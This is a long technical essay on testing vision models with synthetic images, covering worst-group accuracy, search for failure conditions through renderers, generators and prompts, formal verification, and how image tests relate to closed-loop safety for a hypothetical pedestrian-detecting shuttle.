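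Vision-language models can classify images without any training for the task, but by default they keep any shortcuts they learned from the internet. *StarFT* (2025) reports a gap of 61 points between average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for such models, which its method reduced to 50. Training on the task can close most of the gap. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), a CLIP model averaged 92.9% and reached 88.9% in its worst group after being adapted with AFR, which retrains the last layer with more weight on difficult examples. The two studies used different models, so the difference isn't entirely due to the training.

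Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public CLIP-type models, the largest with 3.6 billion parameters. One of their test sets, UrbanCars, is synthetic. Its makers pasted a city or country car onto a city or country background and added a city or country object, such as a traffic light or a cow, which gives eight groups of images.

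Ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to the score in the worst group. The correlation between accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 0.27. It was 0.68 on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which only one misleading attribute, gender, goes with the correct answer, hair colour. These three models had similar ImageNet scores:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Worst group on UrbanCars |
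|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 (ViT-gopt-16, 384 pixels) | 85.0% | 73.6% |
| SigLIP (ViT-SO400M-14, 384 pixels) | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| MetaCLIP2 (ViT-bigG-14, 378 pixels) | 83.0% | 31.2% |

With only two possible answers, guessing would score about 50%. A score of 31.2% in one group suggests that the surroundings regularly led the model to the wrong answer. Chance is unlikely to explain the differences. Almost all the published UrbanCars scores are multiples of 0.4 points, which would fit groups of 250 images, giving a margin of error of about 6 points.

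Larger models did not reliably help. Sarridis and colleagues compared 26 pairs of models that differed only in size. The larger model had higher ImageNet accuracy in 25 pairs, by 2.6 points on average. On UrbanCars, its worst-group accuracy was higher in 12 pairs and lower in 13, with an average change of −4.2 points. Such an even split is better evidence that larger models don't help than that they do harm. Size correlated with accuracy on images where the background and object both matched the car (0.52), but hardly at all where neither did (0.16).

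The training data seemed to matter more. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a carefully filtered collection, had an average worst-group accuracy of 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. These averages cover models that also differ in design, so Sarridis and colleagues go too far in attributing the gap to filtering alone.

Tan and colleagues report a similar pattern for larger vision-language models that answer in words. The 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 had higher average accuracy than the 11-billion one (76.0% versus 74.5%) and higher accuracy in the worse group (70.5% versus 69.3%), but it also had a larger gap between groups (11.1 points versus 10.1). In Gemma 3, by contrast, the gap fell from 10.5 points in the smallest version to 2.1 in the middle one, then rose to 3.2 in the largest. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and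 newer ones may behave differently.

### Whether only statistics count

Wiesbrock argues that a model trained on examples will always make some errors, so a single failure is weak evidence about its quality. Developers can't find and correct a faulty line of code, as they could in ordinary software. Users may be quite satisfied with a model that misclassifies one image in 10,000. Wiesbrock and Großmann therefore ask for a test set that is complete, representative and large enough for statistical conclusions.

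The best argument for this position is that the average determines how many people the detector misses. If the bus has 100,000 encounters with pedestrians a year, 500 of them in the bad condition, the detector misses 200 pedestrians in that condition and 1,990 in the others. Raising the detection rate in the bad condition from 60% to 98% would prevent 190 misses, while raising it in the other conditions from 98% to 98.5% would prevent about 500. A team that looked only at its worst condition could choose the less useful improvement.

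Zhao adds that worst-case evaluation is often unnecessary when nobody is trying to fool the model. The worst case matters much more for security than for natural conditions such as fog, because an attacker searches for the detector's weak points.

The objection is that an average doesn't show who is exposed to the errors. If someone walks along an unlit part of the route in a dark coat on foggy nights, the detector misses them at a distance 40% of the time, however well it performs at noon. The average also depends on how often each condition occurs, which may change. If the bad condition made up 3% of encounters in a foggy winter, the overall miss rate would rise from 2.2% to 3.1% with the same detector.

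Wiesbrock's point about repairs is also weaker for conditions than for single images. Developers may be unable to correct an error on one image, but if a detector misses 40% of pedestrians in a condition they can describe, such as foggy nights, they can collect more training images of that condition or keep the bus out of service when it occurs.

People who want to limit severe failures, however rare, can argue that thousands of correct detections do not offset a death. Li and colleagues connect their measure to the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which judges an arrangement by how well the worst-off group does. On this view, people in conditions where the model performs badly have a claim to protection even if they are few.

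At its strictest, this demand would allow no misses, and no detector could meet it because every detector misses somebody. Applying it to conditions instead of individual scenes helps only if the conditions aren't too narrow. If the team kept adding factors until each condition contained a single scene, the worst-condition score would be zero. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes adversarial training, which trains a model against the worst case, as overly conservative, and proposes making models robust to most variations of an input instead of all of them.

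In practice the positions are closer than they sound. Wiesbrock himself requires the railway system to meet its limit for each skin colour, not just on average. The remaining disagreement is about how small a group can be and still have its own limit. Statistics can't settle that, but they can be used to calculate how much testing each limit would require.

One compromise is to weight failures by severity. If a miss in the bad condition were ten times as likely to injure someone as a miss elsewhere, its 200 misses would count as 2,000, about half of the total risk. But the pedestrians in this condition are far away, and the bus may still detect them as it gets closer. If a miss there were half as dangerous as one elsewhere, the condition would account for about 5% of the risk. The ranking of conditions can therefore depend more on severity estimates than on detection rates, and image tests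 don't measure severity.

Another compromise is to require both a good weighted average and a minimum score in every condition. The shuttle's operator might ask for an average of at least 97% and a minimum of 95%. The detector meets the required average but clearly fails the minimum. Checking a minimum of 95% also takes far fewer images than checking a failure rate below 1%. If the detector makes no mistakes, 129 images per condition are enough to support the claim for all 36 conditions jointly, which is 4,644 images in total instead of 23,580.

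## Searching for the conditions in which a model fails

The shuttle's 36 conditions are few enough to test one by one, but each contains countless scenes. On a foggy night, a distant pedestrian in a dark coat may be 16 metres away or 50, and may stand in front of a hedge or an oncoming car's headlights. If the detector fails in only a small part of this range, a few hundred random pictures could easily miss that part. A search uses the results so far to choose the next scene to generate, so it can concentrate on scenes where the detector is close to failing.

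### The search problem

Let θ be a list of settings for a scene, such as distance, fog density and the angle of the headlights. R is the generator, F the model under test, y the correct answer and L the loss. The tester looks for the θ that makes

L(F(R(θ)), y)

as large as possible, within a set Θ of allowed settings. Θ should vary only nuisance factors, because otherwise y may change during the search.

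Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, start from a scene θ and look for the smallest change π that changes the model's answer, so that F(R(θ + π)) ≠ F(R(θ)), where R is the renderer and F is the model. An attack on pixels looks for the smallest change δ to an image x such that F(x + δ) ≠ F(x). Because π can change only what the renderer has a setting for, it can't give every pixel its own tiny change, as δ can, which a real scene would hardly ever produce. However, "smallest" is harder to define for π. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that a single measure may not be able to compare changes as different as a rotation and a change of weather.

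Unlike random sampling, a search aims to find failures, so its results can't be used to estimate how often a model fails. If a search generates 1,000 pictures and the detector misses the pedestrian in 400 of them, that doesn't mean the detector's miss rate is 40%. The scores on ImageNet-D's hand-picked hard images have the same limitation. Wiesbrock and Großmann's test checks a model's accuracy by sampling scenes according to how often they occur, and they think that methods for finding systematic errors could be used alongside it.

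### Following gradients through a renderer

Jain and colleagues use a differentiable renderer, which computes a picture and how each pixel would change if a setting changed slightly. Standard training software can compute how the loss depends on each pixel. If turning the headlights by one degree makes a pixel 3 steps brighter, and each step raises the loss by 0.02, then the loss rises by 0.06 per degree through that pixel. Adding up these products over all pixels shows how the loss responds to the headlight angle, and the sums for all the settings make up the gradient. The software moves the settings a little in the direction that raises the loss, renders the scene again and repeats.

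In their main experiment, they rendered 12 kinds of object, such as aeroplanes and buses, and tested VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. The searches changed several settings at once, mainly the object's rotation. For comparison, they drew rotations at random and by Halton sampling, which spreads points evenly over a range.

| How the settings were chosen | Accuracy of VGG-16 |
|---|---|
| Original pictures | 98.6% |
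| Gradient search, most effective of three versions | 48.5% |
| Gradient search, least effective version | 65.7% |
| Random, up to 17 degrees either way | 83.0% |
| Random, up to 43 degrees either way | 58.2% |
| Halton, up to 17 degrees either way | 75.7% |
| Halton, up to 43 degrees either way | 27.4% |

Halton sampling produced lower accuracy than gradient search, but Jain and colleagues report that it needed five times as many trials to find an effective failure. The drop in accuracy also varied widely between objects. Under the most effective search, accuracy on buses fell from 96.9% to zero, while accuracy on aeroplanes fell only from 99.9% to 88.3%.

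Computing gradients requires access to the network's weights, and gradients are of little use for factors without intermediate values, such as the type of vehicle. The search can also stop at a local maximum, where every small change lowers the loss although a very different scene would raise it. A tester without the weights can try searching on another network and reusing the pictures it produces. ResNet-50 recognized only 58.8% of the pictures from the most effective search, which had targeted VGG-16.

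### Searching inside a generator

A trained image generator can replace the renderer, as in the GAN experiment by Dunn and colleagues described in the first section. They also used gradients to decide how to shift the values inside the generator, but limited the total size of the shift. The limit started at 1, and after every step the software multiplied it by 1.03 and added 0.1. It reached 4.2, the average shift that fooled an ordinary ResNet-50, after about 19 steps. It took about 75 steps to reach 36, roughly the average for the three other classifiers. A typical search took around a minute.

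The search succeeded for over 80% of the starting images with each of the four classifiers. In one case, it changed the classifier's label from "volcano" to "goldfish" by darkening the sky, adding lava, flattening the slope and putting rocks in the foreground. Nobody had to list these features beforehand, but the search changes them all together, so the tester still has to work out which ones mattered. If the shuttle team got such a result, it would have a picture of a missed pedestrian but wouldn't know which conditions to avoid or collect more training images for.

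### Evolutionary search over simulator settings

Most simulators can't compute gradients, but an evolutionary search needs only a score for each picture. DESIGNATE, a 2024 method by Attaoui and colleagues, combines evolutionary search with the realistic re-rendering described earlier. It varies the position and direction of the car that carries the camera to test a network that segments street scenes.

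1. The software draws five random groups of 12 settings and keeps the group that contains the worst result.
2. For each setting, the software makes a realistic street picture, and the network under test segments it.
3. Each picture gets two scores, one for how accurately the network finds cars and one for how much the picture resembles those already saved. Low scores are better for both.
4. The software mixes the settings of good candidates, adds small random changes, and tests the new settings.
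5. It keeps the best 12 of the old and new settings and repeats the process for 100 generations.

The second score stops the search from returning hundreds of versions of one failure. When the researchers left it out, the network did slightly worse on the pictures, but the pictures were more alike.

The network's average intersection over union for cars was 0.54 on DESIGNATE's pictures and 0.69 on pictures from random settings. The medians were closer, at 0.77 and 0.85. A randomly chosen DESIGNATE picture has a 39% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen picture from the other set, where 50% would mean no difference. Attaoui and colleagues call the difference practically significant, but it is small on the scale they use. Most of the difference comes from the lowest-scoring pictures. On at least a quarter of DESIGNATE's pictures, the network did not label a single car pixel correctly.

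### Searching through text prompts

In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) look for failures that depend on a rare combination of features. Their method, PromptAttack, fills in a template to make prompts such as "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest". The viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background could be combined in 18,720 ways. They used combinatorial testing to choose 1,230 prompts that cover every combination of values for any three features, and generated 16 images of each with Stable Diffusion. They then ranked the prompts by the median probability that a classifier gave to a particular wrong class. All the prompts were chosen in advance, so the search did not adapt to earlier results.

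The prompt quoted above ranked first in the search for minivans mistaken for snowploughs. VGG-16 made this mistake in 25% of the pictures. ViT-B/16, a newer type of network, made it in 300 of 1,000, although it was consistently right when only one feature had changed. Metzen and colleagues suggest that this happens because snowploughs are more often orange and more often pictured in snowy forests, and because a rear view hides the plough. In a second experiment, they found that a classifier labelled some groups of people, such as old African men with long hair, as apes in up to 25% of pictures.

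The sweep tested only 6.6% of the combinations. It would probably find a failure that depends on three features, but if a failure required one exact combination of all five, the sweep would have only about a 7% chance of testing it.

### Newer searches

These four studies are now mainly of historical interest, because the networks they tested are old and image generators have improved. More recent methods rely more on large models, as in the feature-tree tests by Mozumder and colleagues. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and reward, to find a vision-language model's weaknesses. The method varies the questions about an image rather than the settings of the scene, moving to finer details and new combinations of skills.

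Current commercial models can still fail after very simple changes to an image, as the exposure tests by Jung and colleagues showed for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The companies do not publish these models' weights, so outside testers have to use methods that need only the models' answers.

### When the search exploits the generator

Even in a random sample, a few mislabelled pictures can make up a large share of the recorded failures, as calculated earlier. A search for the largest loss is likely to increase that share. If the generator leaves out a labelled pedestrian, the detector correctly assigns a high probability to the street being empty, and the picture gets almost the highest possible loss. A picture with a half-visible pedestrian gets only a moderate loss, so the search favours mislabelled pictures over difficult scenes.

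Attaoui and colleagues saw this when they compared DESIGNATE with two older methods. TACTIC changes the weather in real photographs and searches for the version on which the network does worst. The median score for cars was between 80% and 90% for sun, night and snow at night. It was 10% for rain and daytime snow, but the cars had disappeared from those pictures, so the low scores don't show how well the network handles cars in those conditions. The other method, DeepJanus, looks for pairs of similar pictures where the network gets one right and the other wrong. Its search drifted towards cars so far away that they covered only a few pixels.

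A poor generator can make a search for failures look more successful. On simulated pictures of Mars, the search lowered the median score to 0.32 without realistic re-rendering and to 0.49 with it. Attaoui and colleagues attribute the difference to unrealistic pictures from their simulator.

The first precaution is to limit the search space. DESIGNATE rejects a setting if the camera car is off the road, if there are no cars in the picture, or if cars fill more than 40% of it. Dunn and colleagues keep the shift as small as possible because they assume a small change rarely alters the correct label. This assumption can fail, as in one of their examples, where the search changed the model's prediction from "mountain tent" to "Norwich terrier" partly by adding a rock shaped much like a dog.

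People therefore need to check the pictures too. Dunn and colleagues had someone who didn't know the study's purpose judge every picture, and left out those that no longer showed the original object. In the study by Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 30 people named the objects correctly 98% of the time, but gave the changes a median realism rating of only 6.67 out of 10.

Matched control images can automate part of this work. For each realistic street picture, DESIGNATE also runs the network on the plain simulator picture of the same scene. The network normally does better on the realistic picture. If it scores more than 0.1 lower there, the GAN has probably left out a car, and DESIGNATE discards the realistic picture.

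This check may let false failures through. A realistic picture with a score of zero passes only if the simulator picture scored at most 0.1, so the network failed on both. The network might be unable to see the cars, but the cars might also be tiny, because a single car pixel satisfies the lower limit. Attaoui and colleagues observed that distant cars tend to vanish when the GAN redraws a scene. Some of the zeros that make up a quarter of DESIGNATE's results may therefore be false failures. A minimum car size would remove many of them. The check can also discard a real failure if the network has trouble only with the realistic picture.

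A second model can also serve as a control. VGG-16 mistook 25% of the orange minivans for snowploughs, but ConvNeXt-B, a newer classifier, did so on only 1% of the same pictures. If the generator had drawn snowploughs instead of minivans, both models should have done badly. When both models fail, the comparison doesn't show whether the cause is a shared weakness or a bad picture.

Metzen and colleagues also rank combinations by their median result, so that a few bad pictures out of 16 have little influence. But this can hide real failures. If the shuttle's detector confidently missed 40% of the pedestrians in some condition and confidently found the rest, its median loss there would be close to zero. The median also doesn't help if most pictures of a combination show the wrong object. Metzen and colleagues say there is no reliable way to recognize such cases without a person or some other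 source of correct labels.

### Confirming a failure

A single failure from a search only suggests what makes the model fail, and that hypothesis has to be tested. The search keeps the worst of thousands of results, and some of those are bad by chance, like the minimum scores in the previous section. Suppose the shuttle team's search returns a picture in which the detector missed a pedestrian in a dark coat, 41 metres away in fog at night, with an oncoming car's headlights behind them.

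The team should first generate the scene again with the same settings and new random seeds. If the detector misses the pedestrian in only 1 of 20 new pictures, the cause was probably a chance detail of the original picture. If it misses the pedestrian in 11, the settings contribute to the failure.

Next, the team estimates the failure rate over a range that it can describe, say 35 to 45 metres, while everything else about the street varies. The detector misses 90 of 200 new pedestrians, or 45%, with a 95% interval from about 38% to 52%. The team must leave the pictures from the search out of this estimate.

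The team then changes one factor back at a time, again with 200 new pictures for each change:

| Scene | Pedestrians missed |
|---|---|
| As found | 45% |
| Headlights off | 6% |
| Light coat | 15% |
| No fog | 42% |

The failure nearly disappears without the headlights, and a light coat also reduces it a lot. Removing the fog makes a difference of 3 points, which could easily be chance. The team has found a problem with dark coats against headlights, which it would have misdescribed as a problem with fog if it had stopped at the first picture.

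The last step is to find or stage a real example. Metzen and colleagues searched a large collection of internet pictures for orange minivans in snowy forests and picked 16 by hand. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 each misclassified 8 of them as snowploughs, so the failure also occurs in real photographs. ConvNeXt-B made this mistake on only 1% of the synthetic pictures but on 6 of the 16 real ones. Even with so few pictures, the 95% interval for its error rate on real ones is about 15% to 65%, well above 1%. Either the generated minivans were easier to recognize than real ones, or the selection favoured confusing photographs. Either way, the synthetic pictures correctly revealed the type of error but were a poor guide to how often each model makes it.

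### What an unsuccessful search shows

A search gives a lower bound on the worst loss in the domain but no upper bound. If the highest loss found is 0.4, the worst loss is at least 0.4 and could be much higher. A search does not give a failure rate either. As calculated earlier, 299 independent random pictures without a failure support the claim that a detector fails on fewer than 1% of scenes in a condition. The same number of pictures from a search would not support that claim, because each picture depends on the ones before it and they may all come from a small part of the domain.

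How low the measured accuracy falls also depends on the search method. With the least effective version of their method, Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured an accuracy of 65.7% for VGG-16, 17 points higher than with another version. They could not have known in advance which version to use, since a different one worked best on ResNet-50.

Their retraining experiment shows that known failures are not enough to test a retrained model. After they trained VGG-16 on pictures from the most effective search, it recognized 95.0% of the pictures that the search had found for the original network. When they ran the search again on the retrained network, its accuracy on the new pictures was 87.9%. That is still a large improvement on the 48.5% before retraining, but testing only on the known failures would have overestimated it.

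To judge how much an unsuccessful search reveals about a model, a tester can plant a failure and see whether the search finds it. Metzen and colleagues built 20 classifiers, each with a known flaw, such as a tendency to call a car a truck if it had a certain colour, type and background. They then used PromptAttack to look for the flaw among 100 combinations. With 16 or more pictures of each combination, its ranking of the combinations was close to the best possible. It did much worse with two later versions of Stable Diffusion, which they attributed to pictures that followed the prompts less faithfully.

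The shuttle team could similarly make its software discard every detection of a dark coat at dusk between 40 and 45 metres. If the search misses this flaw, its failure to find others is only weak evidence that there are none. If it finds only this flaw, the team has some evidence that there are no others of similar size and kind, but the search could still have missed a narrower one. Dunn and colleagues accordingly describe tests based on their method as necessary but not sufficient.

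### Proving the absence of failures

Formal verification checks all the allowed settings at once by calculating with ranges instead of single values. Suppose a setting z between −1 and 1 controls the brightness of a pixel, which is 0.5 + 0.2z. The model computes 2 × brightness − 0.4 and reports a pedestrian if the result is positive. The brightness must lie between 0.3 and 0.7, so the result lies between 0.2 and 1.0. Because the result is always positive, the model reports a pedestrian in all of the infinitely many pictures that z can produce.

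In large networks the ranges become too wide. If a model subtracts one pixel from another and the two always have the same brightness, the true result is 0. A method that keeps a separate range for each pixel can show only that the result lies between −0.4 and 0.4. The software then has to divide the settings into smaller pieces or leave the case unresolved.

Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify*, applied this idea to a generator joined to a vision model. Their method either proves that the model's estimates stay within an error bound for every image the generator produces within a range of settings, or returns a counterexample. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) handled networks of nearly 100,000 neurons and checked, for instance, whether a classifier still labels someone as bald as the head turns. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized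 Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, extended such proofs to weather effects and changes of style.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) verifies a whole braking system, in which a network repeatedly computes a braking command from a camera image. The generator takes the state of the system and a few physical conditions, such as lighting, each with a stated range. It is small enough to train in under a minute on one high-end graphics processor. The software divides the possible starting states into cells and samples each cell for failures. It then tries to prove the remaining cells safe by computing bounds forwards from the start and backwards from a collision.

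On a greyscale version of the task with an existing GAN, the method resolved every cell, whereas the best earlier verifier left 38% of the state space unresolved. On the colour version, with the new generator, it resolved over 80%. "Resolved" includes cells in which the software found a failure, so these figures don't measure the share of safe states. Simple uniform sampling was enough to find most of the failures, probably because a braking task has far fewer settings than a street full of people.

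The proof covers every image the generator can produce within the stated ranges, and no others. This can make it too strict. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) found that a GAN's settings can produce images far beyond what the camera would record, so a verifier may fail to prove a system safe because of images that will never occur. The paper's generator avoids this by producing exactly one image for each state, but then the proof doesn't cover changes in lighting.

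The proof can also be too weak, because real scenes may lie outside the generator's range. Akinwande and colleagues state that their guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the generator is faithful. They cite evidence that failures found with such generators also occur in real systems, but this does not show that the proofs carry over too. If the shuttle team's generator cannot produce the glare of oncoming headlights, a proof over all of its images will not cover the pedestrian in the dark coat when that glare is present.

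## From image tests to a claim about a system in use

Suppose the shuttle's detector has passed its synthetic tests. The operator now wants to conclude that the bus is robust enough to carry passengers on its route, by day and by night, at up to 25 km/h. That conclusion depends on five premises:

| Premise | Evidence an assessor would ask for |
|---|---|
| The domain description covers the scenes the bus will meet | A comparison of the factor list with recordings and incident reports from the route, since nobody can prove the list complete |
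| The images show what their labels and conditions state | Human checks of a random sample from every condition, including images the detector got right |
| Results on synthetic images hold for real ones | Paired tests, with some staged real images from the doubtful conditions |
| The team tested enough images in each condition | The number of independent scenes and a confidence interval for every condition |
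| The detector's score tracks harm | Tests of the whole bus, in which a missed pedestrian affects what the bus does |

If an assessor is 90% sure of each of the five premises and the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all of them hold is 59%. If one is false, the bus may still be safe, but the image tests would not show that it is.

Better images can't establish that a detector's score corresponds to harm, because harm also depends on the rest of the system. The detector only reports where people are. A tracker links these reports from frame to frame, a planner decides whether to brake, and the brakes take time to act. Some missed detections have no consequences. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) gives an example in which a car fails to detect the vehicle ahead but doesn't hit it because that vehicle is going faster.

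### Separate images and closed loops

In an open-loop (offline) test, the model runs on a fixed set of images, so its output doesn't affect which image comes next. In a closed-loop (online) test, the model's output controls a real or simulated car, and the next image depends on where the car has gone.

In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues ran both kinds of test on two networks that steer a car from camera images. They added a third network and more scenarios in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021). The three networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, came from a public competition. They were trained on video of real roads and control only the steering.

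The domain description for the larger study has 32 attributes of the road, the vehicle, the weather and the surroundings, with constraints such as a limit of 20 km/h on steep curves. The attributes allow more than 2³² combinations, so the researchers used pairwise testing to choose 90 scenarios. They ran each scenario in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator.

For the image test, the simulator produced a sequence of images labelled with the steering angle the road required. A network passed if its average error was below 2.5 degrees. For the closed-loop test, the network steered the simulated car and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the middle of its lane. The researchers chose the 2.5-degree limit because a car off course by that much at 30 km/h drifts about a metre in 2.7 seconds, a cautious figure for a driver's reaction time.

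| Network | Passed both tests | Passed on images, failed in the loop | Failed on images, passed in the loop | Failed both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The two tests disagreed in 46% of scenarios for Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda. Passing the image test was a weak predictor of how well the car would keep to its lane. The three networks passed it 194 times, but the car stayed in the middle of its lane in only 44 of those scenarios (23%), compared with 17% of all 270 runs.

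Failing the image test meant more, since 74 of the 76 cases that failed it also failed the closed-loop test. Ul Haq and colleagues write that large errors on images "always" led to severe violations, but their table contains two exceptions. Both were borderline, and the researchers believe the car would have drifted further on a longer road. But the networks failed 83% of all closed-loop runs, so about 63 of the 76 would have failed there even if the two tests had been unrelated.

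The researchers attribute the disagreement to small errors that accumulate. In one scenario the network was never wrong by more than a degree on any image, yet the car ended up over 1.5 metres from the middle of its lane. The images in the image test always show the road from a car on the correct course. When the network steers the car in the loop, a small error moves the car to one side, the next image shows the road from there, and the next error can add to the first.

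Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of limits. At 60 km/h, a car that is 2.5 degrees off course drifts two metres in 2.7 seconds, so the image test was lenient for fast scenarios. The researchers report that halving the limit changed the counts but left many disagreements. The rank correlation between steering error and distance from the middle of the lane, which doesn't depend on any limit, was below 0.5 for all three networks.

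These networks were also poor drivers, and better ones might give different results. The percentages also depend on the scenarios. In the smaller study, which used 50 scenarios, the tests disagreed in 44% of cases for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur, so Chauffeur's figure almost doubled when the scenarios changed.

A further weakness is that the networks were trained on real video but tested on simulated streets. Ul Haq and colleagues first compared 92 simulated sequences with similar stretches of real video, and counted a pair as consistent if the average steering errors differed by at most 2.5 degrees. For Autumn, 96% of pairs were consistent, compared with 97% for Komanda and 66% for Chauffeur. But the networks' average errors on the real video were only about 0.9 to 1.4 degrees, so the average error could more than double in the simulator and still count as consistent. The study is good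 evidence that image tests and closed-loop tests differ within a simulator, but weaker evidence about how often these networks would leave their lane on a real road.

### Whether image tests can save simulator time

A closed-loop scenario took up to 20 or 30 minutes to simulate, so Ul Haq and colleagues looked for conditions in which the image test could replace it. They had software learn rules from the results, such as "on a straight road with paved surroundings, the two tests agree", then ran more scenarios to check each rule. The best rule for predicting agreement was right only 71% of the time and applied to one network. A rule for predicting disagreement was more accurate. On curved roads, the two tests disagreed about the Autumn network in 95% of cases.

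The researchers expect image tests to be enough when there is no loop, for instance if a system only warns the driver. The shuttle's detector is part of a loop, because braking changes what the camera sees next. But a missed pedestrian doesn't push the shuttle off course the way a steering error does, so the figures for steering networks don't necessarily apply to the detector.

### What later comparisons found

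*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) had already reported weak agreement between the two kinds of test for simulated driving. It also found that the correlation depends on which error measure the tester uses.

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella later repeated the comparison by Ul Haq and colleagues with changes to the method, and added a radio-controlled model car. When they looked at the place just before a failure and used similar-looking images and accurate labels, failures on images were consistent with failures of the whole car, both in simulation and on the physical track. This is plausible, because an average over a whole drive can hide a large error at one bend. But to choose those images, a tester must first run the closed-loop test to find where the car fails. The replication therefore shows that image errors can explain failures, but gives less reason to think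 they can predict them.

The evidence is more favourable for object detectors. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) put 16 detectors into the same simulated car, changing only the detector. All 16 used lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Their average precision correlated with the number of collisions at 0.90 (ignoring the sign), and at 0.96 when nearby objects counted for more. Computing such a score takes about four minutes, while the driving test takes three days per detector.

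This result is encouraging for a team choosing between detectors, but there are three reasons for caution. Schreier and colleagues point out that they used only one planner, and another might react differently to the same misses. They also took half of the detectors from midway through training, which probably widened the range of quality and so raised the correlation. Most importantly, they calculated average precision from recordings of the same drives in which they counted the collisions. Those recordings included any awkward positions that a detector's mistakes had brought the car into, whereas a fixed set of synthetic images would not.

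Comparisons of complete driving systems show that the choice of score matters. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) examined eight systems. The distance between a system's planned path and a human driver's path did not correlate significantly with the quality of its closed-loop driving (−0.36). A combined score that also accounts for safety and progress had a correlation of 0.90, although it still ranked some systems in the wrong order. Its collision component alone had a correlation of only 0.45, because nearly all the systems scored close to the maximum.

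Scoring a system by its distance from a human's path can also make a test too strict. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that such measures often penalize valid alternatives. If the human driver overtook a parked van and the system waits behind it, the system gets a bad score for a safe decision. The survey recommends treating open-loop scores as indirect evidence and adding at least one closed-loop test, in which other road users react. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the system with the smallest path error did not drive best in closed-loop tests, though the one with the largest error drove worst.

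### When misses come in runs

A detection rate doesn't show how the misses are spread over time. Suppose fog hides a pedestrian standing in a shuttle's path until the shuttle is 22.5 metres away. At 25 km/h, the shuttle travels 6.9 metres per second. It covers 3.5 metres during a half-second reaction time and needs another 12 metres to stop with gentle braking of 2 m/s², so it has to detect the pedestrian by the time it is 15.5 metres away. That leaves one second for detection, or ten frames at ten frames per second.

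A single missed frame costs 0.7 metres, which hardly matters if the next frame is correct. But in the shuttle's worst condition, the distant pedestrian in dark clothing on a foggy night, the detector misses 40% of pictures. The chance that the bus brakes too late depends on how those misses are distributed:

| Pattern of misses (40% of frames in every row) | Too late if one detection is enough | Too late if the bus needs four detections in a row |
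|---|---|---|
| Each frame is independent | 0.01% | 58% |
| Misses come in runs of one second on average | 15% | 32% |
| The detector misses the same 40% of pedestrians in every frame | 40% | 40% |

If misses are independent, the chance of missing all ten frames is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. If the detector never recognizes certain coats against certain backgrounds, the chance is 40%. The middle row uses a Markov chain, in which the chance of a miss depends only on the previous frame. After a miss, the chance of missing the next frame is 90%, so the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.4 × 0.9⁹, or about 15%.

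Independent misses are not always the safest pattern. To avoid braking for false detections, many systems wait until they have detected an object several times. Schreier and colleagues, for example, passed an object to the planner only after tracking it for four consecutive frames. With such a rule, a detector that keeps losing the object may never produce four detections in a row, and independent misses become the most dangerous pattern in the table. Identical image scores can therefore correspond to very different risks, and which pattern is riskiest depends on software that the image test leaves out.

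Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues observed both effects in simulation in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They replaced the perception software with a program that had the position of every object and added errors. In one set of tests, a car had to approach another vehicle and follow it to a red light, while a two-state Markov chain determined when the car failed to detect that vehicle. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75% and then levelled off. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more, and the car could often avoid a collision at a low detection rate if every gap was short.

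In another test, a pedestrian crossed the road and the program detected the pedestrian in every frame, but sometimes reported a new object. As the chance of this approached 50%, the driving software could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, did not predict that their paths would cross and did not brake. An image test would have given this system a detection rate of 100%. Piazzoni and colleagues compare the result to a fatal 2018 accident in which an experimental self-driving car hit a pedestrian. When they placed a pedestrian in the middle of the road, the software failed even with perfect information, because of a planning fault that no test of a detector could have found.

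The length of a detection gap that causes harm depends on the system. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker forgets the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead sometimes went undetected for more than 0.4 seconds on a simulated highway. When detection resumed, the software treated the vehicle as new and braked 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27% of runs ended in a collision.

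The shuttle's misses will probably be correlated, because successive frames show the same coat, fog and background. To measure this, the team has to generate image sequences of whole approaches instead of separate pictures, and record the longest run of misses in each. The generator must keep the pedestrian and the street the same from frame to frame, because redrawing the coat with new random details each time may break up runs of misses that would occur in reality.

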